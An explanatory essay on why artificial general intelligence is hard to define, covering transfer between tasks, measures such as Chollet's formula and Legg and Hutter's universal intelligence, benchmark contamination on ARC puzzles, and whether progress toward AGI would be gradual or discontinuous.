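# Why artificial general intelligence is considered hard: transfer between tasks as its definition, and whether it arrives gradually or suddenly

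## What general intelligence, transfer and discontinuous progress mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose competence is not limited to a fixed set of tasks. Researchers roughly agree on this definition, but they disagree about how to measure AGI and whether it will develop gradually or appear at a threshold. One way to measure it is by how well a system reuses what it already knows, so that it needs less data and effort to learn each new task.

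### Narrow and general systems

General intelligence is usually contrasted with narrow systems, even very capable ones. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than any human scientist. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists both as superhuman but narrow, because each is superhuman only at the task it was designed for. *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineering society IEEE, similarly defines AGI as a machine "whose competence transfers across arbitrary tasks and domains", while a narrow system cannot apply what it has learned anywhere else.

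The distinction between narrow and general AI is less clear than these examples suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, counts a later version of AlphaFold as "general-purpose" AI because people can adapt models of that type to a variety of tasks. This standard is much lower than the one for AGI, and most of today's language models easily meet it. Generality comes in degrees, and much of the disagreement is about how general a system must be to count as AGI.

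The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud was worried about military production that could run without people, and so defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take the place of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation.

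The term spread by a different route, which Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". They thought the title was too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that term implied that everyone else's work was "weak AI", and the philosopher John Searle had used it for a different idea, about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He concedes that "general" is a problematic word, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

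Goertzel's early definition, quoted in the newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, emphasizes learning more than Gubrud's does. It requires that a system be able to *learn* to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Gubrud's test is mostly about what a machine can do when it is first switched on. A machine with an enormous stock of ready-made skills might meet Gubrud's definition but not Goertzel's, because it could still be a poor learner.

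### What goes into a language model

Much of the recent evidence on both questions comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected simple units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly to make the output less wrong. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a language model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next. To write a sentence, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again.

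Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model processes a vast amount of text and, at each position, receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit if that probability was one in two, and 10 bits if it was one in 1,024. This rule isn't specific to translation, arithmetic or law. The model learns what it does about those subjects because it helps predict the next token.

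Developers then train the same weights further. Fine-tuning uses a narrower set of data, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, the model attempts a problem in mathematics or code, a program checks the result, and training makes the sequences of tokens that led to correct answers more likely. This means nobody has to write out an example solution. Developers have relied heavily on this method to produce reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came mainly from bigger models and more computing power and data in pretraining.

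A model can also pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a good model given a few invented words and their invented plurals will usually follow the pattern when asked for the plural of another. What it learns this way lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input. Continual learning, by contrast, would mean learning new things over months of use and retaining them without losing old skills. IEEE lists it among the abilities that people most often say larger models and more data will not provide on their own.

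Finally, the harness is the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything in an agent except the model, and dates the phrase "harness engineering" only to February 2026. The description in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) is more useful: the harness controls what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system stores its notes and when it may stop.

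When "the AI" gets better at something new, the improvement may be in the weights, the context or the software harness around the model, and only some such improvements mean that the machine has become better at learning. Liu reports a problem about algebraic groups on which GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, gave a wrong proof. GPT-5.5 gave a correct one in 44 minutes inside a harness called Rethlas, which passes each draft to a separate checking agent with a fresh context. Rethlas also supplies written instructions modelled on how mathematicians attack hard problems, so some of the success came from what people already knew about that type of task.

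### Generalisation and transfer

Someone who learned to drive in Leeds can also drive in York. The streets are new but the task is the same, and coping with new cases of a known task is ordinary generalisation. Transfer is when learning one task changes how fast or how well a person learns another, as when a car driver needs fewer lessons to drive a lorry than someone who has never driven. Transfer can also be negative. A British driver in a French hire car may reach for the gear lever with the left hand out of habit, although the lever is on the right.

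Machines show the same difference. A model trained on enough nineteenth-century romantic English poetry can recognise a new poem in that style, which is generalisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes models that learned to predict protein structure and that people then used for other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind to them. This is transfer, because what the models learned from the first task helps with different ones.

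Measuring how much the earlier training helped requires a comparison with a similar model that has had no training on protein structure but is given the same data about binding. If the model without that training needs more data to reach the same standard, the difference is the transfer. If it needs less, the transfer was negative. Researchers have several formal measures of that difference, but all of them require a learner without the earlier experience.

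Mastering several tasks does not prove that a system transfers what it learns from one to another. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with a single general learning method, but each player it produced was narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so nothing learned about chess carried over to Go.

Any definition of transfer depends on somebody deciding where one task ends and the next begins. If the task is "continue this text", a language model that translates a letter and then debugs a program is generalising within one very large task, but the same behaviour looks like transfer if translation and debugging count as separate tasks. It often helps to ask instead about distribution shift, meaning how far the data a system now meets differ from the data it trained on. Liu's comparison of competition mathematics with research illustrates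 this. Competitions have a fixed syllabus and a large archive of old problems, and the techniques behind those problems work again on new ones. In research, a technique that solved one problem often fails to carry over to the next, and the frontier is by definition not in the training data. Calling both "mathematics" hides most of what makes research harder.

### Jumps, changes of rate and speed

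People who argue about whether AGI will come "suddenly" can mean at least three things by the word. One is a discontinuity, or jump, in which a single advance pushes some measure of progress well above what earlier progress would have led people to expect. This definition comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The paper measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so a one-off gain of 20 points on a trend of 2 points a year is a ten-year jump.

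AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* corrects for time by dividing the gain since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracting the years that passed. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now stands at 800, the gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the discontinuity is 95 years. A field that makes no progress for a century and then makes up the whole shortfall at once therefore scores zero. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

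A jump in progress differs from a lasting change in its rate, and both differ from progress that is simply fast. Suppose a test score has risen 2 points a year and stands at 48 in year 4. The table below shows different ways the score could continue, next to an unrelated quantity that has doubled every year from the start.

| Year | Old trend | Jump in level | Change of rate | Fast but continuous |
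|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 54 | 32 |
| 6 | 52 | 72 | 60 | 64 |
| 7 | 54 | 74 | 66 | 128 |
| 8 | 56 | 76 | 72 | 256 |

With the jump, the score rises 22 points in year 5. That is eleven years' progress in one year, so it counts as a ten-year discontinuity. The old pace then resumes. With the change of rate, the score in year 5 is only two years ahead of schedule and hardly anyone would remark on it, but the slope has permanently tripled. The two scores are equal in year 9, at 78, and after that the score with the change of rate is higher. By year 8 the doubling quantity makes the largest gains in the table, but it has no discontinuity because anyone who had plotted its past could have predicted every figure.

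A sudden jump and a faster rate of progress can occur together. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) records that a superconducting material of 1987 raised the record temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and that progress was much faster afterwards. It can be hard to tell a jump from a change in rate while events are still unfolding. AI Impacts generally does not treat one surprising gain as a new rate, and redraws the trend only after two in a row.

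Speed causes the most confusion, because "gradual" progress in this debate can be fast. The word means that progress follows its existing curve. If AI systems helped to build better AI systems, each step might come only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts points out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, though if the pace rose quickly enough, it would feel much like one to the people living through it. Some people who expect continuous progress also expect it to become extremely fast.

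Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on what is measured and which trend it is compared with. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than any exponential.

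Some measures are certain to jump. The number of AGI systems in the world will go from zero to one on a particular day, however gradual the progress before it, just as the number of scooters once did. AI Impacts sets such cases aside and argues that if the first of a kind really mattered, it would also cause a jump in something broader that people were already measuring, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right, at least as a demand on anyone who claims AGI will arrive suddenly, because the claim isn't a prediction until they specify which measure will jump.

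### One ability or many

How general intelligence arrives depends partly on what it is. If it is a single ability, such as a way of learning that works on almost anything, it may arrive suddenly, with performance on many tasks improving together once somebody discovers it. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. The argument is that people tend to discover a simple technology in very few steps, perhaps one, and if the technology is also valuable, each step is a huge gain on some measure. If deep learning is already that algorithm, further progress would come mostly from more hardware and would normally be smooth. AI Impacts finds the argument weak in any case, because people have invented many simple things before and sudden jumps in progress have still been rare.

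Now suppose that generality is the sum of thousands of partial transfers. For example, knowing the grammar of one language helps in learning another, and the habit of checking proofs helps in checking programs. No single transfer adds much, so generality should increase gradually.

Neither inference is certain. Even if general intelligence is a single ability, it could develop gradually, since a universal way of learning might at first need too much data to produce impressive results and then improve for decades. If it instead needs several parts working together, steady progress on each of them could still end in a sudden change in what the whole system can do. An aeroplane with wings and an engine, for example, can't make a controlled flight until it also has a means of steering.

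## General intelligence defined as reusing what has been learned

If general intelligence is mainly an ability to learn, a test score is poor evidence of it. Suppose two students each get 90% in a Portuguese exam. One grew up in Lisbon, and the other started learning the language in September. Only the second student's score is evidence of a gift for languages, and it is weaker evidence if she already spoke Spanish.

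### How data and built-in knowledge buy a high score

Developers can give an AI system a head start on a test by writing knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's programmers did with chess, or by training it on so much practice material that little in the test is new to it. *ARC-AGI Series*, a web page from ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known set of puzzle tests, argues that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" skill. The score then doesn't show how well the system itself generalises.

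Practice material has become easy to produce. The first ARC-AGI puzzles took months to make by hand, and each has only about three to five worked examples. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes a program that generates new examples for all 400 puzzles in the public training set. Moffitt used it to make 100,000 examples for checking entries in a programming contest, but a developer could just as easily train a model on them.

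The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeated often enough, this produces millions of puzzles, and a "new" one in the test will closely resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score. The foundation's report on its previous competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), treats the problem as a new form of contamination,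 which arises because models reason best about subjects covered in their training.

How efficiently a system learns something new is harder to fake. Developers can't train a system in advance for a task they did not foresee, so a system that masters one quickly must owe more of its success to its own learning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, prefers a definition based on prediction, but sees a practical benefit in one based on efficient learning, because it would remove the unfair advantage that large companies' data gives them in comparisons.

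### The n-th task and the first

The idea predates language models by decades. In *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1996), Thrun observed that nearly all machine learning treated each task as though the learner had never seen another. People face many tasks over a lifetime, and what they have already learned often lets them generalise correctly from a single example.

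Thrun tested the idea on photographs. The new task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one picture of each. Some programs had only those two pictures, while others also had 100 pictures each of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a Coke can and a book. None of the extra pictures showed a shoe or sunglasses, but a program could learn from them which differences to ignore, such as those caused by turning an object, moving it or changing the light.

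In one version, Thrun trained a neural network on pairs of the older pictures to judge whether both showed the same object, whatever it was. The network could then compare a new picture with the single picture of the shoe.

Programs without the older pictures classified about 60% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of those that used the older pictures reached about 75%, the exception being a network that learned all the objects at once and reached only 62%. Thrun concluded that transfer mattered more than the choice of algorithm, but the network's result suggests that how a program uses earlier tasks matters too.

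With 20 training examples, the ordinary neural network reached 88% and the best transfer method 91%. Earlier knowledge helped most when data were scarce, so a test that allows plenty of practice may hardly distinguish a learner that transfers well from one that doesn't transfer at all. The experiment also favoured transfer, because recognising one object has a lot in common with recognising another. Thrun acknowledged that the approach depends on the tasks being related.

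### Cumulative learning

Thrun's programs received pictures already sorted by task. Outside a laboratory, nobody sorts experience into tasks. In *Cumulative Learning* (2019), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues ask whether playing tennis against Rafael Nadal is a different task from playing against Roger Federer, and whether doubles, a game against a child, or squash would be different tasks too. A learner in the physical world has to work out for itself which past experience is relevant.

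In cumulative learning, a learner keeps one body of knowledge and continually merges new information from many contexts into it. It does this by default, whether or not the information helps with the current task. Learning doesn't stop after a training phase, and transfer needs no separate step because knowledge from any context is available in every other. New information can also correct or refine what the learner already knew. Cumulative learning resembles continual learning but demands more than retaining skills, since a learner could keep a hundred skills for years without any of them improving the others.

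Thórisson and colleagues also distinguish forward transfer, the effect of present learning on future tasks, from backward transfer, its effect on tasks already learned. If a system scores 85% at sorting butterflies but drops to 60% on them after learning to sort birds, the backward transfer is minus 25 points. In 2019 they described backward transfer in much of machine learning as extremely negative, because learning a new task often wiped out the old ones almost entirely. Any learner with limited memory has to forget something, and a good one would forget what it is least likely to need.

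Cumulative learning is a more convincing description of how people learn than Thrun's neat sequence of tasks, but it is much harder to turn into a test. Thórisson and colleagues list more than a dozen characteristics on which cumulative learners can differ, from how they store experience to how many things they can learn at once, but give no way to combine them into a score. They present their own two systems, NARS and AERA, which combine several of these characteristics, only as steps in the right direction.

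### Measuring transfer

Forward transfer between two known tasks is easier to measure. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) sets out the usual measures. It covers programs that learn by trial and reward, but the measures suit any learner whose performance can be plotted against its experience.

Suppose a learner has to sort photographs into five kinds of bird. Starting from scratch, it needs 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy. An identical learner that has already studied butterflies needs only 2,500. The table shows the rest of their progress. Accuracy rises in a straight line between the rows.

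| Bird examples seen | From scratch | After butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 35% | 80% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 90% |

The *jumpstart* is the difference in performance before any practice on the new task, here 20 percentage points. It is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure how the learner learns once practice begins.

*Time to threshold* is the amount of practice a learner needs to reach a chosen standard. To reach 80% accuracy, a learner who has studied butterflies first needs 2,500 examples instead of 10,000, or a quarter as many. The benefit depends on the standard chosen, since at 50% the same learner needs 625 examples instead of 5,000, or an eighth as many. Changing the standard can also reverse the order of two learners. Chen gives the example of one student who learns quickly but slows down at 90%, and another who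 starts slowly but is the faster of the two from there on.

*Final performance*, which Taylor and Stone call asymptotic performance, is the level at which learning stops. Both learners finish at 90%, so the butterflies made no difference on this measure. It can be hard to tell when a learner has finished, and the measure ignores how much data the learner used. It is the least useful of the four measures for a definition of intelligence based on how efficiently a system learns.

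The *transfer ratio* takes in the whole learning curve:

$$r = \frac{\text{area with transfer} - \text{area without transfer}}{\text{area without transfer}}$$

If each learner has to classify every photograph as it arrives, the area under its curve is the number it gets right. Over 20,000 photographs, that is 13,500 for the learner that starts from scratch and 17,125 for the one that learned butterflies first, so the ratio is 3,625 divided by 13,500, or about 0.27. A ratio of zero would mean the earlier task made no difference, and a negative ratio would mean it did harm. The ratio also depends on how long the experiment runs and which correct answers are counted. It rises to about 0.63 if the experiment stops at 10,000 photographs, and to about 0.38 if it runs to 20,000 but the count leaves out the one in five that guessing would get right. Taylor and Stone noted both weaknesses. They found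 no researchers using the ratio in the papers they surveyed, and hoped it would be used more often.

None of these figures count the examples used in the earlier training on butterflies. If that training took 6,000 examples, the experienced learner used 8,500 in all, still fewer than the 10,000 needed from scratch. If it took 9,000, the total is 11,500, and learning the new task from scratch would have taken fewer. With a second new task and the same saving, the total would be 14,000, compared with 20,000 for learning both from scratch. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods they surveyed left out the earlier training. That is reasonable if a system had already learned the first task for some other reason, but less so if a person picks the first task purely to help with the second.

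None of the measures works well for comparing learners across domains. Earlier learning might reduce the data one learner needs for birds by three quarters and the data another needs for chess by half, and there is no obvious way to decide which learner is more general.

### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system already knew, what it experienced in training and how far the tasks go beyond that training.

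The formula puts all of these in the same unit by using algorithmic complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces something. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while no short program can print a million random letters. The solution to a task is also a program, so it has a length too. One can also measure how many more bits someone would need to write the solution if they already had some other information.

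*Generalisation difficulty* (GD) compares the shortest program that handles every training example with the shortest program that reaches the required standard on new cases. It is the number of extra bits needed to get from the first program to the second, divided by the length of the second. GD is zero if the first program also solves the new cases, and close to one if it is almost no help in producing the second.

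*Priors* (P) are the share of the solution's information that the system already has when the task begins, whether a programmer put it there or the system learned it from earlier tasks.

*Experience* (E) is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training, again measured as a share of the solution's length. Irrelevant data add nothing, and repeated information counts again only if the system failed to absorb it the first time.

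For a single course of training on a single task, the core of the formula is GD / (P + E). Suppose two systems reach the same score on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 300 bits of relevant knowledge, so P is 0.3. They train on the same examples, and the simplest program that fits those examples is 400 bits short of the full solution, so GD is 0.4. System A goes through the examples once and takes in the 700 bits it was missing, so E is 0.7. System B retains little from each pass and needs many more. By the time it reaches the same score, it has taken in 1,700 bits, counting information it forgot and had to relearn, so E is 1.7.

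A's result is 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.4, and B's is 0.4 / (0.3 + 1.7) = 0.2. A and B have the same score on the task, but by this measure A is twice as intelligent on it.

Training on near-copies of the test also lowers the result by reducing GD, the top of the fraction. If developers give a system thousands of these near-copies, the simplest program that fits its training data will already solve most of the test, and GD might fall to 0.05. If the system had the same priors, experience and test score as A, its result would be 0.05, an eighth of A's.

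The full formula then averages over courses of training and over tasks. With some of its indices left out, it reads:

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a task and $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to the required skill level, $\theta_T$. The weight $p_C$ is the probability of that course, and $\omega_T$ is the value people place on the task. If no course of training brings the system to $\theta_T$, the task contributes zero, so brilliance in one area can't fully make up for being unable to learn in others. ARC Prize defines intelligence more simply as the rate at which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation.

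The formula treats the butterfly learner differently than the transfer measures do. Suppose its earlier training supplied three quarters of what it needed to know about birds. Its priors are then 0.75 and its experience 0.25, while the beginner's are 0 and 1. Both pairs sum to 1, so if generalisation difficulty is also equal, the formula gives both learners the same intelligence. A general improvement in how a system learns should count for more, because it contains little information about any particular solution and so barely adds to the priors, yet it still reduces the information the system wastes in training. By this standard, becoming a better learner is stronger evidence of general intelligence than reusing known facts, although both reduce the number of examples needed for the next task.

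Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every possible object. Even estimating how much a large neural network already knows about a task would be hard. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks and decide how much each one counts. The formula mainly shows which quantities a fair comparison would hold constant.

### Human efficiency as the standard

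ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. *ARC-AGI-3* defines it more fully as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition requires both breadth and efficiency. A machine would not qualify if it could learn every human skill but needed a thousand times as much practice, or if it mastered chess in an afternoon but could never learn to cook.

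Oddly, this definition could include a machine with few skills on the day it is switched on and exclude one that already did most paid work. ARC Prize accepts the second consequence, and calls automating most valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

The foundation tries to keep prior knowledge out of its tests by using puzzles that depend on things people know from birth or learn very early, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. A puzzle in written English would favour whoever had read the most. To measure efficiency, the 2026 test counts the actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar environment and compares the count with the number people needed. The foundation chose actions as a single stand-in for data, time, computing power and risk.

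That choice makes people and machines easy to compare but leaves a good deal out. Reasoning steps and tool calls between moves don't count as actions, so a system could compute for an hour before every move, at great expense, and still match a person who moved at once. The count also excludes everything the system learned in pretraining. The tasks have to be novel enough to make up for the missing P in the formula, which works only as long as nobody has trained a system on something very similar.

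### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree with Chollet that the ability to learn is what matters, but want to drop the word "general". The group, which includes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. On this view, he is good at chess only by human standards, and people adapt well mainly to the kinds of task that mattered in evolution.

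Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to this line of argument, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They said it rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and that with the resources they do have, they can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The reply is fair, but it hardly counts against Chollet. He measures learning under limited resources and calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, so the disagreement with him on this point is mostly about vocabulary.

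The proposed alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. Measuring learning is more practical than listing what a system can already do, because the number of possible skills has no limit and the list would never be finished. Unlike the ARC Prize definition, the proposal doesn't use human performance as the target, because systems that improve by playing against themselves can exceed it without imitating people.

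The proposal leaves important terms vague. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they don't define "useful". Speed also needs a unit, and they mention realistic limits on resources without specifying them. Developers could reduce learning time in hours by adding hardware, or the number of examples needed by adding pretraining. If speed were the only measure, they could get a good result by spending more, much as they can with a test score.

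A system can also learn quickly without reusing what it learned before. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to get the best results, since tasks that share one network can compete for its capacity and reduce performance on each other. They hope that specialists will build on broad knowledge learned from unlabelled data, but their definition doesn't require it. A method like AlphaZero's, which learned each game from scratch, could do well on their measure if it learned new tasks fast enough.

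## Rival definitions and the objections to this one

Most other definitions of general intelligence measure what a system can achieve instead of how efficiently it learns. A good learner tends to end up doing many things well, so the two measures usually agree. They differ when a system has had an enormous amount of training, or hardly any.

### Reward across all computable environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, also helped write its most abstract definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can be a program or a person pressing buttons. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action.

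In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Nobody tells the agent how its environment works, so it has to learn.

The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

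$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward, at most 1, that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's algorithmic complexity in bits, the same kind of quantity Chollet's formula uses. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one 10-bit environment counts as much as 1,024 20-bit environments. The weighting favours agents that try simple explanations first.

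Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment and has a tiny weight. A program that only keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher.

Nobody can calculate this formula exactly either, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter defend it by comparing it with the definition of randomness. No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random, but if people defined randomness as passing such a set, someone could build a regular sequence that passed every test. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't provide a test for intelligence.

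A more awkward problem is that the formula gives most of its weight to very simple environments. Legg and Hutter concede that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because human brains are specialised for handling human senses. The formula also gives full credit for built-in knowledge. Slow learners score lower because they miss rewards while they learn, but a program with ready-made strategies could score well without learning much.

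### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares systems with people who already have the relevant skill. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these is "emerging" AGI, which performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The paper puts the chatbots of September 2023 at that level.

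Their framework is based on capabilities rather than the processes behind them, so a system need not think like a human or be conscious. The system must still be able to learn new skills, which brings the framework closer to Chollet's definition than its emphasis on performance suggests.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the test, what share of them a system must pass and whether any are required. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%. Their table has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into levels.

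### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), set the standard at the abilities of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by finding which results on mental tests tend to rise and fall together. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems and visual processing. Each is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI. One of the ten, long-term memory storage, is the ability to keep learning new information and retain it.

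The list of abilities comes from earlier research on people, which prevents a developer from passing by choosing favourable tasks but is also a weakness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes its own list of human cognitive abilities, acknowledges that some may not matter in machines and that machines may have abilities people lack. A test can also measure different things in different systems. For example, repeating a long string of digits is hard for a person but trivial for a computer.

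### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition measures something that affects almost everyone. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They also point out that a capable system creates no economic value until people use it, and laws or social attitudes may prevent that.

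Hendrycks and colleagues note that narrow products such as the iPhone can earn billions too. They mention a cruder test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, whether an AI could generate $100 billion in profit. That test would mostly measure a company's success.

### What each family leaves undefined

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups the many definitions by what they count as an achievement, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) groups them by the general idea behind each. The table combines the main criticisms from both works.

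| What the definition counts | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|
| Tasks performed | Which tasks, and which humans set the standard |
| Economically valuable work | Which occupations, how much supervision and at what cost |
| A list of abilities | When the list is complete, and whether the abilities add up to general intelligence |
| One underlying mechanism | How to check for it, since some proposed mechanisms are impossible to compute |
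| Ability to learn new tasks | What counts as learning: examples in the input, fine-tuning or full retraining |

Aguilera Briones then tested a common claim from 2023 to 2025, that AI systems were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim holds only if performance on a chosen set of tasks is enough to count as AGI. The systems rated "emerging" on the DeepMind levels and did not qualify as AGI under the ability profile or the learning definition. The result under the economic definition was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the sorting and scoring alone, so other researchers might group the definitions differently, but these results follow fairly directly from the definitions.

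*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no one-sentence definition can work. A system is general only relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a resource budget. Anyone who leaves one of these unstated can change it later and reach a different conclusion about whether the system is general.

### Why users might care only about performance

One objection, as Aguilera Briones puts it, is that if a system does expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding some further quality looks like metaphysics. Someone who needs a contract translated, for example, has no reason to ask how quickly the translator learned Portuguese.

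Once their work changes, users do care whether the system can learn, because without learning, a high score on last year's tasks is weak evidence about next year's. Kriuk describes a typical product whose accuracy drifts after release. An engineer notices, adjusts the data, retrains the model and releases it again. The product seems to the customer to run by itself, but people are adapting it. If it needs five engineers every quarter, their wages are part of the cost of slow learning.

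This answer is strong for work that changes but weak for a buyer with one stable task, who should look at performance on that task. Chollet could accept this, since he writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that his isn't the "one true" definition and that others may be valid in other contexts.

### Pretraining that looks like learning

Kriuk objects that a system could satisfy a definition based on learning by using very broad pretraining to simulate learning. Suppose a language model sees three rounds of an unfamiliar card game and then plays well. It may have worked out the rules from those rounds, or its training text may have described a nearly identical game.

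The objection that pretraining undermines evidence of transfer is partly wrong. Using knowledge of other card games to learn a new one is transfer, and people do it too. Pretraining undermines that evidence only when it included the new task or something very close to it.

Testers can check for that by changing the task. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. For the card game, a tester could invent a rule, then show one copy of the model real rounds and another copy rounds with shuffled results. If only the first copy plays well, it learned from the real rounds. If both play well, the model could already play. But the experiment tests only one game at a time and doesn't show how the model would handle a task unlike anything in its pretraining.

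### No common unit for people and machines

It is unclear what it would mean for a machine to learn "as efficiently as a human", because there is no common measure for their experience. A twenty-year-old has a brain shaped by evolution and two decades of seeing, talking and handling objects, while a language model has processed more text than anyone could read.

Chollet's formula measures a system's prior knowledge and experience in bits, which nobody can do in practice. He suggests instead comparing systems that start with similar knowledge and go through similar experience. Researchers can do this with two language models by training both on the same text, but they can't do it with a machine and a person, because the person has had a human childhood that they can neither undo nor give to the machine. Chen describes an even more idealized comparison, in which every system has unlimited data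 and computing power, which no real test can provide, so that only their algorithms differ.

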